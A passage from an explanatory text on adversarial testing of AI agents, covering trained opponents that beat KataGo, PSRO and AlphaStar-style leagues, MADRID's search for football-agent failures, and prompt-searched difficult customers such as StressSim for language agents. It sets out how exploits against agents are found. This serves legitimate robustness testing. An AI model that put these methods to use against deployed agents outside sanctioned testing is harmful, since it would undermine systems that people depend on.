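Ma and colleagues gave the predators a single score based on how often they caught the prey and how often they collided with it. The trained prey reduced this score to 52% of its normal level when observations dropped out at random, 56% when the prey could see only a limited distance, and 59% when part of the map was hidden. These reductions were 32%, 27% and 50% larger than those from ordinary victim-play.

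These results probably overstate the predators' weaknesses. The "normal" prey moved at a fixed speed in a fixed direction until it hit something, which made it easy to catch. The trained prey mostly used its speed to flee to the edge of the map. In one set of tests, the predators caught it in 49% of episodes when it could see everything and in 54% when it could not see them at all. Much of its success may therefore have come from running away fast rather than from exploiting a flaw in the predators. A comparison with prey trained by self-play is more informative, because those prey had also learned to escape. When observations dropped out at random, the predators caught prey trained with the new method less often than prey trained by either self-play or ordinary victim-play in 47 of 50 scenarios.

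### Searching with a model of the tested agent

KataGo and the opponents trained against it choose moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network estimates who is winning there, and the search averages that estimate into the values of the moves that led to it. At the searching player's own turns, the pass follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

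$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate for positions reached through move $c$, $p(c)$ is the probability the network assigns to $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined through $c$, and $N$ is the total for all available moves. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours promising moves that the search has examined little.

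Wang and colleagues modified search so that, on the frozen agent's turns, it draws the reply from the agent's own network. The search can then plan to exploit the mistakes the agent is likely to make. Ordinary search assumes that the other player reasons in the same way and chooses the replies that are worst for the searcher, so it rejects a trap that a good player would see, even if the frozen agent would fall for it.

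Simulating all of the agent's search soon takes too much computation, but simulating a little of it can help. The opponent lost nine of 50 games against KataGo playing with a million visits per move, and in five of those losses it had been winning until it made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues replayed the five mistakes with some of KataGo's search simulated, the opponent found the right move every time. In three cases, 100 simulated visits per reply were enough. If the opponent examines 600 positions of its own, this adds about 60,000 visits per move, or 6% of the number KataGo uses.

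The opponent's win rate was highest when it searched with between 128 and 600 visits. Searching further did not help, so its success did not depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

A tester who can play against the agent but not query its network could train another network to predict its moves. Wang and colleagues expect this to take a very large number of Go games.

### Two attacks on KataGo

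In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player with the larger area wins.

The opponent that Wang and colleagues call the *pass-adversary* trained for about 20 GPU-days and played some 92,000 games. Its target was the strongest KataGo network of the time, playing without search at roughly the level of a top-100 European player. The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

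The opponent secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board. Human players would normally agree that these stones were lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules used here leave them in place, and KataGo scores nothing for an empty region that also borders enemy stones. KataGo could have captured them but passed too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, its network on average predicted a win by about 135 points, although KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86.

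Wang and colleagues think the games were so unlike KataGo's self-play that its predictions became unreliable. Some observers suspected instead that KataGo was only following human custom by passing in a position it regarded as won, but the researchers reply that they had switched off all its options for human-style play. The weakness was narrow, because the pass-adversary could not exploit KataGo once KataGo used 32 or more visits per move.

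The researchers then hand-wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside completely secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a *seki*, a standoff between two groups, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass, but the patched program was not allowed to pass. An opponent trained from an early KataGo network, instead of from random parameters, learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program consistently, though it lost to the unpatched one.

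Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent from random parameters against the patched program. This opponent, the *cyclic-adversary*, wins in a different way. It starts with a small group of stones that appears to be lost. KataGo surrounds the group, forming a ring, and the opponent slowly surrounds the ring from outside. If KataGo does not react in time, it loses every stone in the ring. In one game the encirclement began at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network misjudges groups that form a loop, which are rare in normal play.

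| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Cyclic-adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched program show that the cyclic-adversary does not depend on a side effect of the patch. They also show that the weakness persists at superhuman strength, since Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players above 128 visits. The figures for the largest searches are less precise. The 72% result comes from 50 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%.

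More search makes KataGo harder to beat but is not a practical defense. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested, which came from games it had lost with a million visits.

Training the cyclic-adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip, but a tester could have found the weakness with less training. A copy saved after 1,206 of those days already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

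### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack called *approximate best response*. It also combines AlphaZero-style training with a search that uses the tested agent's policy, and it can handle hidden information. In poker, each simulated continuation starts by drawing the agent's hidden cards at random, with probabilities inferred from how the agent has bet so far. If the agent rarely bets with weak cards, a bet makes strong ones more likely. The tester must be able to list every possible hidden state and its probability, so the method is hard to extend to a seller whose reasons for refusing a price could be almost anything.

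This work also shows how close such a search comes to the true best response. In Leduc poker, which is small enough to solve exactly, the neural network version recovered 86% of the exploitability of a random player and 93% of that of a trained agent. In no-limit Texas hold'em with four betting options, it recovered 99% for a random player but only 69% for one that always calls. The simple poker opponent of Lisý and Bowling recovered 65% for the random player and 99% for the one that always calls. Its assumption that nobody bets again is exactly right against a player that always calls. Running both searches and keeping the better result gives a tighter lower bound on exploitability than relying on either one.

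Wang and colleagues report that approximate best response won 90% of Go games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits. The replica is proprietary and has no record against human players, but from indirect comparisons they put it somewhere between the world's top 300 and slightly above the best human. The KataGo results are therefore stronger evidence that superhuman play can coexist with a serious weakness. The two teams attacked different agents, so the results don't show which training method is better.

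The exploits differ too. The opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won by reaching final positions that the replica's network misjudged under computer scoring. Human players would have removed the lost stones and given the replica the win. This exploit is therefore more like the pass-adversary's than the cyclic-adversary's, whose captures would also win under human rules.

### Confirming that the weakness is real

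The earlier comparison of KataGo, its opponents and human amateurs helps to show that the opponents do not beat KataGo simply by being better players. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both the pass-adversary and the cyclic-adversary. The cyclic-adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice grade. The comparison was slightly unfair to the opponents, because they used KataGo's network to predict their human rivals' replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the outcome, since both adversaries did badly even against some other KataGo networks.

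An agent might also fail against anything unfamiliar, in which case training an opponent adds little. Simple scripted opponents are an easy way to test this. Gleave and colleagues used one robot that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Each won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the contest between runner and blocker, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the trained opponents' success there. In the penalty shoot-out, however, the two won as many as 30% to 50% of games, and the trained goalkeeper's results need to be compared with that rate. In Go, a script that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as white against unpatched KataGo without search, but four visits of search per move were enough to stop it.

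The next step is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears. For the robots, this meant hiding the blocker from the runner, and for the pass-adversary, it meant banning early passing. For the cyclic-adversary, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. KataGo's stones formed a ring in one position and a broken ring in the other, but the score and the best next moves were almost the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. If a seller walks away when a buyer mentions a rival, a tester could replay the negotiation without that sentence.

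Testing the opponent on other agents shows how widespread a weakness is. Without further training, the cyclic-adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary also predicted their moves using KataGo's network rather than their own, so the rates probably understate the programs' vulnerability. Losing every game would not have disproved KataGo's weakness, since a flaw can be specific to one agent.

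Replication by a person is especially convincing because it shows that the weakness does not depend on a precise sequence of moves that only a machine could find. A Go expert on the team studied the cyclic-adversary's games and used the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest then available on its server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. He later beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the same strategy against several leading programs. Someone testing a customer-service agent can run the same check by giving a colleague the transcripts and asking them to reproduce the result in different words.

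Wang and colleagues published these results in 2023, and their main target was a KataGo network from 2022. KataGo's training has since changed, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents that won most of their games against its strongest networks from December 2023 and May 2024 (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Finding out whether a later Go program is vulnerable would require a new attack on it, because an old opponent's failure against a new network shows only that the old attack no longer works.

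## Finding more than one weakness with a population of opponents

An opponent trained by victim-play usually settles on one way of beating the tested agent, so one run tends to expose one weakness. Repeating the training may not reveal another, because the same behaviour still earns the most reward. In the earlier sale example, a buyer rewarded by regret gets 15 for haggling and 20 for mentioning a cheaper rival. Every run that learns well will end with the buyer mentioning a rival, so even after twenty runs the tester won't know that the seller concedes too easily to haggling.

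Repeated runs can also miss the same weakness for the same reason. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe this problem in a video game where players build an economy and an army in real time. A player that has learned to fight on the ground does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it cannot yet use them well. Learning to do so takes thousands of correct steps, which trial and error is very unlikely to produce, so runs from different random starting points may all keep fighting only on the ground.

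Testers therefore keep a *population*, a stored set of different opponents, and design each new run to produce an opponent unlike the earlier ones. Some methods change what the new opponent trains against. Others keep the tested agent as the target and reserve a place in the population for each kind of failure.

### Double oracle and PSRO

Self-play does change the target, but always to the latest version, which is how the rock-heavy agent ended up cycling through paper, scissors and rock. The *double oracle* method avoids this by keeping the old strategies. It comes from McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, who studied a robot planning a route past sensors that an adversary had placed. A table of every route against every set of costs the adversary could impose would be enormous, so the method works on a small part of it:

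1. Give each player one or a few strategies.
2. Find the equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies in their sets.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, this time choosing from all the strategies in the full game. The routine that does this is the *oracle*, and each player has one.
4. If neither response earns more than the player's current mixture, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the sets and return to step 2.

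When the method stops, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game, since no strategy outside the sets improves on them. In rock-paper-scissors both players have the same options, so a single set is enough:

| Round | Strategies in the set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Its average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | +1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | +1 |
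| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third of each | Nothing gains | 0 |

In round 2 the mixture gives rock no weight, because paper beats it. But rock stays in the set and becomes useful again once scissors is added. The process then stops at an equal mixture of the three, the only one that none of them can beat, whereas self-play would have repeated the cycle. It had to add every strategy in the game first, which would be impossible in a large game that also required all of them.

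*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a version for games whose strategies nobody can list. Each member of the set is a policy, usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning serves as the oracle. The set starts with a policy that acts at random. In each round, the stored policies play one another to fill in a table of average payoffs, and a solver turns the table into a mixture that gives policy $\pi_i$ the weight $\sigma_i$. Training then looks for

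$$\pi' \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \sigma_i\, u(\pi,\pi_i),$$

the policy with the highest average payoff against opponents drawn from that mixture. These opponents stay frozen while the new policy learns, so this is victim-play against a group. The new policy joins the set, and simulation fills in its row of the table. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, PSRO reduces to repeatedly training a best response to the last version, which can cycle.

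The stopping rule is weaker than the double oracle method's, because a training run that finds no improvement does not prove that none exists.

PSRO trains its policies as responses to one another, so they do not necessarily exploit the tested agent. Of the three strategies in the table, only paper beats the rock-heavy agent. A tester should therefore play every stored policy against the tested agent and use the results to choose which ones to train further. The advantage of PSRO is that its set of policies can include strategies that training against the tested agent alone would never have reached.

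### Fictitious self-play and prioritised sampling

*Fictitious self-play* skips the solver and trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all previous ones. If the first policy in rock-paper-scissors is rock, the first response is paper. Paper is also the best response to the resulting mixture of half rock and half paper, averaging 0.5 compared with 0 for scissors. Scissors overtakes paper only when the history contains more than twice as many papers as rocks. The method is slower than double oracle in this example, but Vinyals and colleagues note that its mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

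Equal weights waste training on opponents that the learner already beats easily. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play draws the hard ones more often. In their work on drones, Gavin and Bronz use this draw for half of the training games and the latest opponent for the other half. They give each stored opponent the weight $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's score against it on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three opponents, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so it meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of the prioritised games.

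The scoring rule determines which opponents count as hard. A fleeing drone that crashes counts as completely beaten, so the pursuers rarely train against drones that fly into the ground. Someone adapting the method to train a seller has to decide how to score negotiations that end without a deal. If they all count as defeats for the seller, a buyer who refuses every offer will look like the hardest opponent and take up most of the training.

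### The exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program from 2019, combined these ideas to play StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents together in a "league" that also kept frozen copies of earlier players.

| Type of agent | Number | Trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Past players, with the hardest drawn most often, and the main agents themselves |
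| Main exploiters | 3 | Only the current main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players from the whole league, with the hardest drawn most often |

The main exploiters look for flaws in the main agents, much as an opponent does in victim-play, and the league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. Training periodically resets both kinds of exploiter to their starting parameters. They lose the skill they had learned, but the main agents have meanwhile trained against the old exploit, so a reset exploiter has an incentive to find a different one.

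A frozen agent does not adapt like this, but a tester can produce a similar effect with a validity constraint. Once the first buyer shows that the seller walks away when a rival is mentioned, the tester forbids mentioning rivals and trains again. Haggling now gives the highest regret, so the second run finds the second flaw. This is probably the simplest way to find a second weakness with victim-play, and it needs no new algorithm. Patching the agent can also work, as it did with KataGo, but the tester must then confirm that the original agent has the new weakness too, since the patch may have caused it.

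The league ran for 44 days, used 32 specialised chips for each agent, and created almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against separate agents trained to follow particular human strategies. Both trends suggest growing robustness. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to at least 1,693. The public games are weaker evidence of robustness because AlphaStar played anonymously and nobody could practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that those games do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play.

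AlphaStar also relied on records of human games, which a tester may lack. Every agent in the league started by imitating those games, and training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Some of the league's variety therefore came from the human records, and a league started from random parameters might be much less varied.

### Searching for different failures on purpose

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for varied failures in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated eleven-a-side football and had trained for 45 days on a large computing system. Their method, MADRID, is a *quality-diversity* algorithm, which collects many good solutions with different features instead of a single best one. It varies the starting positions of the players and the ball. The opposing team is always a copy of TiZero,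 although the same kind of search could vary an opponent's behaviour.

The search divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. It keeps a separate grid for each of 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted players, which gives 8,160 cells in all. Each cell can hold one starting position. After filling some cells at random, the search repeats these steps:

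1. Pick a stored position and its reference policy, and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. Play from the new position twice, once with the reference policy against TiZero and once with TiZero against itself. Scoring a goal is worth 1, conceding one costs 1, and no goal within 128 steps counts as 0.
3. Subtract TiZero's score from the reference policy's. The average over four repetitions is the estimated regret.
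4. Store the position in the cell for its ball location if the cell is empty or its present occupant has a lower regret.

A position competes only with others in its own cell, so a serious failure near one goal cannot displace a milder one in midfield. MADRID found that TiZero was ineffective close to the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. Weaker policies did better from the same positions, which shows that TiZero's failures were avoidable. A reference policy is useful here if it outperforms TiZero from some positions, even if it is weak overall.

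With only four repetitions, step 4 favours positions whose estimates came out high by luck, so a tester should replay the stored failures in fresh games before reporting them.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the TiZero study, describes the framework as adaptable to other domains. For the seller, the tester could put buyers who mention a rival in one cell and buyers who don't in another. One cell would then keep the buyer with a regret of 20, and the other the haggler with 15. The choice of features determines which failures the search can keep apart. If the tester sorted buyers only by their opening offer, both might fall in the same cell, and the search would discard the haggler.

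### Opponents written as programs

When a neural network beats the tested agent, the tester still has to work out how it won. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PSRO loop but has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new policy as a commented program. The prompt contains the rules, the programming interface, and either the source code of opponents in the current mixture or a summary of what they do.

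The researchers compared three ways of producing the program. The simplest accepts the model's first attempt. The second tests the attempt against the mixture and, if it loses, gives the model the score and asks it to improve the program, up to ten times. The most elaborate uses AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many candidate programs, has a language model modify them and favours those that score well. Every experiment ran for 20 rounds of the PSRO loop.

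One test was a 1,000-throw game of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can study its opponent's habits. The final mixtures played against 43 hand-written programs, most of which had some exploitable pattern. The table shows throws won minus throws lost.

| Source of the policies | Average against the 43 programs | Loss to the most damaging one |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, first attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 |
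| Language model, with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Language model, first attempt, told nothing about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Giving the model information about opponents hardly changed the average for first attempts, but it cut the worst loss by about 90%. Showing the model the five opponents with the most weight usually worked better than showing it only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that this is because the mixture often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy, so a minimum-weight rule leaves the model with one opponent to overfit to.

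AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst-case loss of the three methods, though this varied a lot between runs, and it won much less on average. The proposed explanation is that weak opponents get little weight in the equilibrium, so the search gains little from finding programs that exploit them. Testers want programs that can exploit weak opponents, so they should keep the programs from every round instead of relying on the final mixture.

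The other test was Leduc poker over 100 hands. Against three test opponents, AlphaEvolve's mixture averaged 49.3 and lost at most 4.4, while PSRO with neural networks averaged 13.3 and lost up to 58.4. The 4.4 is weak evidence that the mixture is hard to exploit, because two of the three opponents always call or always fold. That loss came against the third, a near-equilibrium player, and an opponent designed to exploit the mixture might win far more.

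The programs are easy to inspect. The best poker program estimates its chance of holding the better hand and how often its opponent folds, then calculates whether a raise is worthwhile. Against an opponent that always folds, it learns to bluff with any hand. A tester who read this code would know to check whether the tested agent folds too often.

So far, this approach has been used only with opponents that were themselves programs, so the prompt could include their code. Most testers work with a neural network or a commercial product. They would have to write a summary from recorded games instead, and the results might depend heavily on how good that summary was. Hennes and colleagues also leave open whether the method can handle games with as much to observe as StarCraft, and acknowledge that the model's training data probably included rock-paper-scissors strategies.

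### Conflicting evidence on learning from copies

Copies of an agent are the easiest opponents to obtain, and a tester may use them to start a population or to train a reference agent. Two studies of language-model agents seem to disagree about how much an agent learns from playing against copies of itself.

*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents two contests for teams of two in the video game Minecraft. In Mushroom War, each team harvests mushrooms from its own area. In Dash & Dine, the teams grow and cook food, and each can destroy crops that the other needs. The paper's agent, TactiCrafter, uses GPT-4o without retraining it. After every two-minute episode, the agent updates its written tactics, its notes on how the game works and its guess about the other team's plans.

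Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, retrained a small model, Qwen2-7B, using a method called SCO-PAL. The method plays 1,000 games of each kind, records how often each move in each position led to a win, and trains the model towards moves that won more than half the time and away from the rest. The team repeated this with different training opponents: a random player, a copy of the model, and a search program at six strengths.

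| | PillagerBench | SCO-PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Two Minecraft contests | Six board, card and dice games |
| What self-play changes | Written tactics and notes | The model's parameters |
| Comparison | The same agent with less self-play | The same model trained against other opponents |
| Evaluation opponents | Scripted teams | A random player, a search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Result | Average points margin rose from −8 to −1.8 in Mushroom War and fell from 3 to −5.2 in Dash & Dine | Self-play did best, raising the average win rate from 32.2% to 50.1% |

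A plausible explanation for SCO-PAL's result is that the model won about half its games against a copy of itself, which gave it a balanced supply of good and bad moves to learn from. It also tried a wider variety of moves than it did against much weaker or stronger players. Duplicating the data from games against the search program to match the amount of self-play data made the results worse, so the benefit of self-play did not come from quantity alone.

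Schipper and colleagues attribute the decline in Dash & Dine to overfitting. They argue that the other team's strategy matters more there, so tactics tuned to a copy of the agent fail against other opponents. Their figures only partly support this. After five episodes against one scripted team, TactiCrafter's margin in Dash & Dine was 4.8 points better against that team than against others. The gap was almost as large in Mushroom War, at 4.0 points, even though self-play helped in that game. However, playing a different team lowered the win rate only in Dash & Dine. The samples are also small, at about 15 games per point on the self-play curves.

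The two findings are compatible, because SCO-PAL's main comparison covers a single round of training, whereas TactiCrafter played the same copy for 20 episodes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their training against earlier versions of the model, the win rate rose at first and then fell slightly in the third round, which they also attributed to overfitting. These results suggest that a little self-play is good practice, but a lot can make an agent's skills too narrow. Neither study compared self-play with a varied population of opponents or trained an opponent to exploit the finished agent. Testers who use copies should check progress against opponents that weren't used in training.

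### Telling a varied population from a large one

A larger population of opponents tests an agent more thoroughly only if its members play differently. Czempin and Gleave trained agents against populations whose members differed only in the random starting parameters of their networks. In Laser Tag, where two players try to hit each other with a beam of light, an attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent trained against 80 such opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. However, training the more robust agent took about 81 times as many steps as self-play. In the game with two landmarks described earlier, populations of more than two opponents helped little more than populations of two. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a handful of high-level strategies.

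A tester can detect duplicates by playing every opponent against several agents, such as the tested seller, its earlier versions and some unrelated sellers, and comparing the scores. Opponents with nearly the same scores against all of them may be doing the same thing, or they may be reaching the same price in different ways, so the tester should also compare their behaviour. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of PSRO methods, lists work on combining diversity in scores with diversity in behaviour.

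Vinyals and colleagues compared leagues by *relative population performance*, the average result when two populations play each other, each using its best mixture of members. Suppose a population that contains only rock meets one that contains rock and paper. The first population loses 1 point per round. Adding 79 more copies of rock changes nothing, but adding paper brings the result to 0. However, the measure reflects general strength, so adding an opponent that loses to nearly everyone but exposes a rare flaw in the tested agent may not raise the score.

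The most useful count is the number of separate causes of failure. Suppose ten buyers each make the seller fail. If eight stop succeeding once the tester removes every mention of a rival, and the other two stop once the seller has a firm minimum price, they have exposed two weaknesses. Similarly, the patch to KataGo showed that the pass-adversary and the cyclic-adversary exploited different flaws. Counting filled cells in a grid like MADRID's is less reliable, because one flaw, such as poor finishing, can fill many neighbouring cells.

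The tester should also record how many runs found each weakness. The chance that the next run will find a new weakness is roughly the number of weaknesses found exactly once divided by the number of runs (the Good–Turing estimate). If 17 of 20 runs found the walk-away flaw, two found the weak haggling and one found something else, that chance is about 5%. The estimate applies only to further runs with the same setup. Runs with a different reward, starting point or validity constraint could find weaknesses that none of the 20 runs could have found.

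## Generating difficult counterparts for agents that work in language

In Go, an opponent chooses among a few hundred legal moves, and the rules determine who won. A customer writing to a service agent can phrase the same request in countless ways, and often no rule determines whether the reply was good enough. An opponent that started training from random parameters, as those that beat KataGo did, would write gibberish and learn nothing from the agent's replies. Testers of language agents therefore start from a language model that already writes fluently and look for ways to make it a more difficult customer.

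Scoring is easiest when the conversation should end with a change to a record. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model follows written instructions to play a customer, and the agent can look up and change orders or bookings in a database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain all the required information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. How much an agent's score changes from one kind of customer to another is therefore more informative than the score itself.

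### Separating the agent's failures from the customer's

A simulated customer can make an agent fail by forgetting what it wanted, contradicting itself or never giving its booking number. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark that varies customers' traits. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated customer made an error critical to the task. An opponent rewarded for every failure would learn to make more of these errors, much as the buyer rewarded for minimising the seller's profit would refuse every deal.

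The remedy is to judge the customer's conduct separately from the outcome. In an example from the rubric in *ARGUS* (2026), a customer with a strict budget of $100 breaks its instructions if it accepts a price of $110. If the agent won't lower the price and the customer says it cannot buy, the customer has behaved correctly, even though the task has failed.

Real customers cause some failures too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorts failed conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into 16 types, covering errors by the agent, the simulated customer and the test environment. With human customers, the success rate was 61%, and it rose to 75% when the researchers excluded failures they attributed to the customer or the environment.

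Validity constraints should still leave the customer free to be difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated customers who request unavailable services, wander off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but still reliably provide everything the agent needs. State-of-the-art agents did significantly worse with them. Researchers wrote these four behaviours by hand, so a test based on them can miss weaknesses nobody thought of.

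### Three ways to generate a difficult customer

*Prompt search* repeatedly rewrites the opponent model's instructions, without changing its parameters, and keeps the versions that cause the agent the most trouble. Reinforcement learning against a fixed agent updates the opponent's parameters, and is victim-play in which the moves are sentences. In *co-training*, the agent also learns, so an attack stops earning rewards once the agent can resist it.

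For the first two methods, the tester only needs to talk to the agent, but co-training needs a copy that the tester can retrain, which the buyer of a commercial product rarely has. Prompt search usually takes the fewest conversations and produces a paragraph that anyone can read. However, it can only find behaviour that the underlying model will produce when asked.

Even unoptimised instructions can have a large effect. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared ordinary simulated users with users who followed adversarial strategies. Across six models, the failure rate rose from 19.2% to 82.7%, and the strategies revealed 2.96 times as many distinct types of failure per conversation.

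### How StressSim searches for a customer

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, describe StressSim, a prompt search that looks for the most damaging valid customer for each task. The customer has three parts, all run by the same small language model:

- The *goal tracker* splits the customer's goal into sub-goals. As the conversation proceeds, it marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by the customer's own error.
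- The *planner* reads the conversation and the tracker's list, then decides what the customer should reveal or ask next, what tone to take, whether to make a mistake and whether to stop.
- The *speaker* turns the plan into a message. It sees only the plan.

The search changes only the planner's instruction, which describes tactics and may not contain the facts of the task. For example, for a customer with a broken office chair, the search produced an instruction to hesitate once before the final step and ask the agent to recap what it was about to submit.

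A conversation counts as valid only if it passes every check by language models. One model checks that the customer stated or confirmed every necessary piece of information before the agent supplied it. Another checks that the customer sounded natural, stayed consistent, let the task progress, avoided excessive repetition and genuinely pursued the assigned goal.

The score combines validity with the agent's progress. Let $S_j$ be 1 if the agent completed the $j$th of $m$ sub-tasks and 0 if it did not, and let $C$ be 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. Then the customer's score is

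$$R=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_j-\beta(1-C),$$

with the penalty $\beta$ set to 5 in the main experiments. Suppose a task has four parts and the agent completes only one. The customer scores −0.25 if the conversation was valid and −5.25 if it was not. A valid conversation in which the agent completes all four parts scores −1. The search therefore prefers a valid customer who causes no failure to an invalid one who causes a complete failure.

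The search then works as follows for each task:

1. Start with one planner instruction and have a language model write several variants.
2. Run a conversation with each variant and score it.
3. Take the best valid variants as parents. Show a language model their scores, the sub-tasks the agent failed, any breaches of validity and extracts from the conversations, and ask for improved versions.
4. Remove exact duplicates, run and score the new versions, and keep the best of the old and new.
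5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and return the best instruction after four rounds.

The whole search uses 20 conversations per task, or 1,000 for a set of 50 tasks. Doubling this to 40 per task lowered one agent's chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, so 20 conversations do not always find the worst customer.

### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A service agent that handles a request correctly only some of the time is not much use. *Pass^k* is the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ conversations succeeded, the estimate is

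$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ conversations that contain only successes. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Sharma and colleagues collected five valid conversations for each task and used $k=4$. A task therefore scores 1 if all five conversations succeeded, 0.2 if four did, and 0 otherwise. This is a demanding standard, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would have a pass^4 of about $0.8^4$, or 0.41.

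The table compares StressSim with a standard customer, who has only the goal, and with the most damaging of four hand-written difficult customers. MultiWOZ is a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks.

| Benchmark | Tested agent | Pass^4, standard | Pass^4, worst hand-written | Pass^4, StressSim | StressSim first attempts judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 96% |
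| MultiWOZ | kimi-k2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 | 94% |
| MultiWOZ | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 | 100% |
| τ-bench retail | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 90% |
| τ-bench retail | kimi-k2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 92% |
| τ-bench retail | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 100% |
| τ-bench airline | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 94% |
| τ-bench airline | kimi-k2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 | 94% |
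| τ-bench airline | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 | 92% |

On retail, kimi-k2.6 succeeded in 27% of conversations but scored zero because it did not succeed at least four times out of five on any of the 50 tasks.

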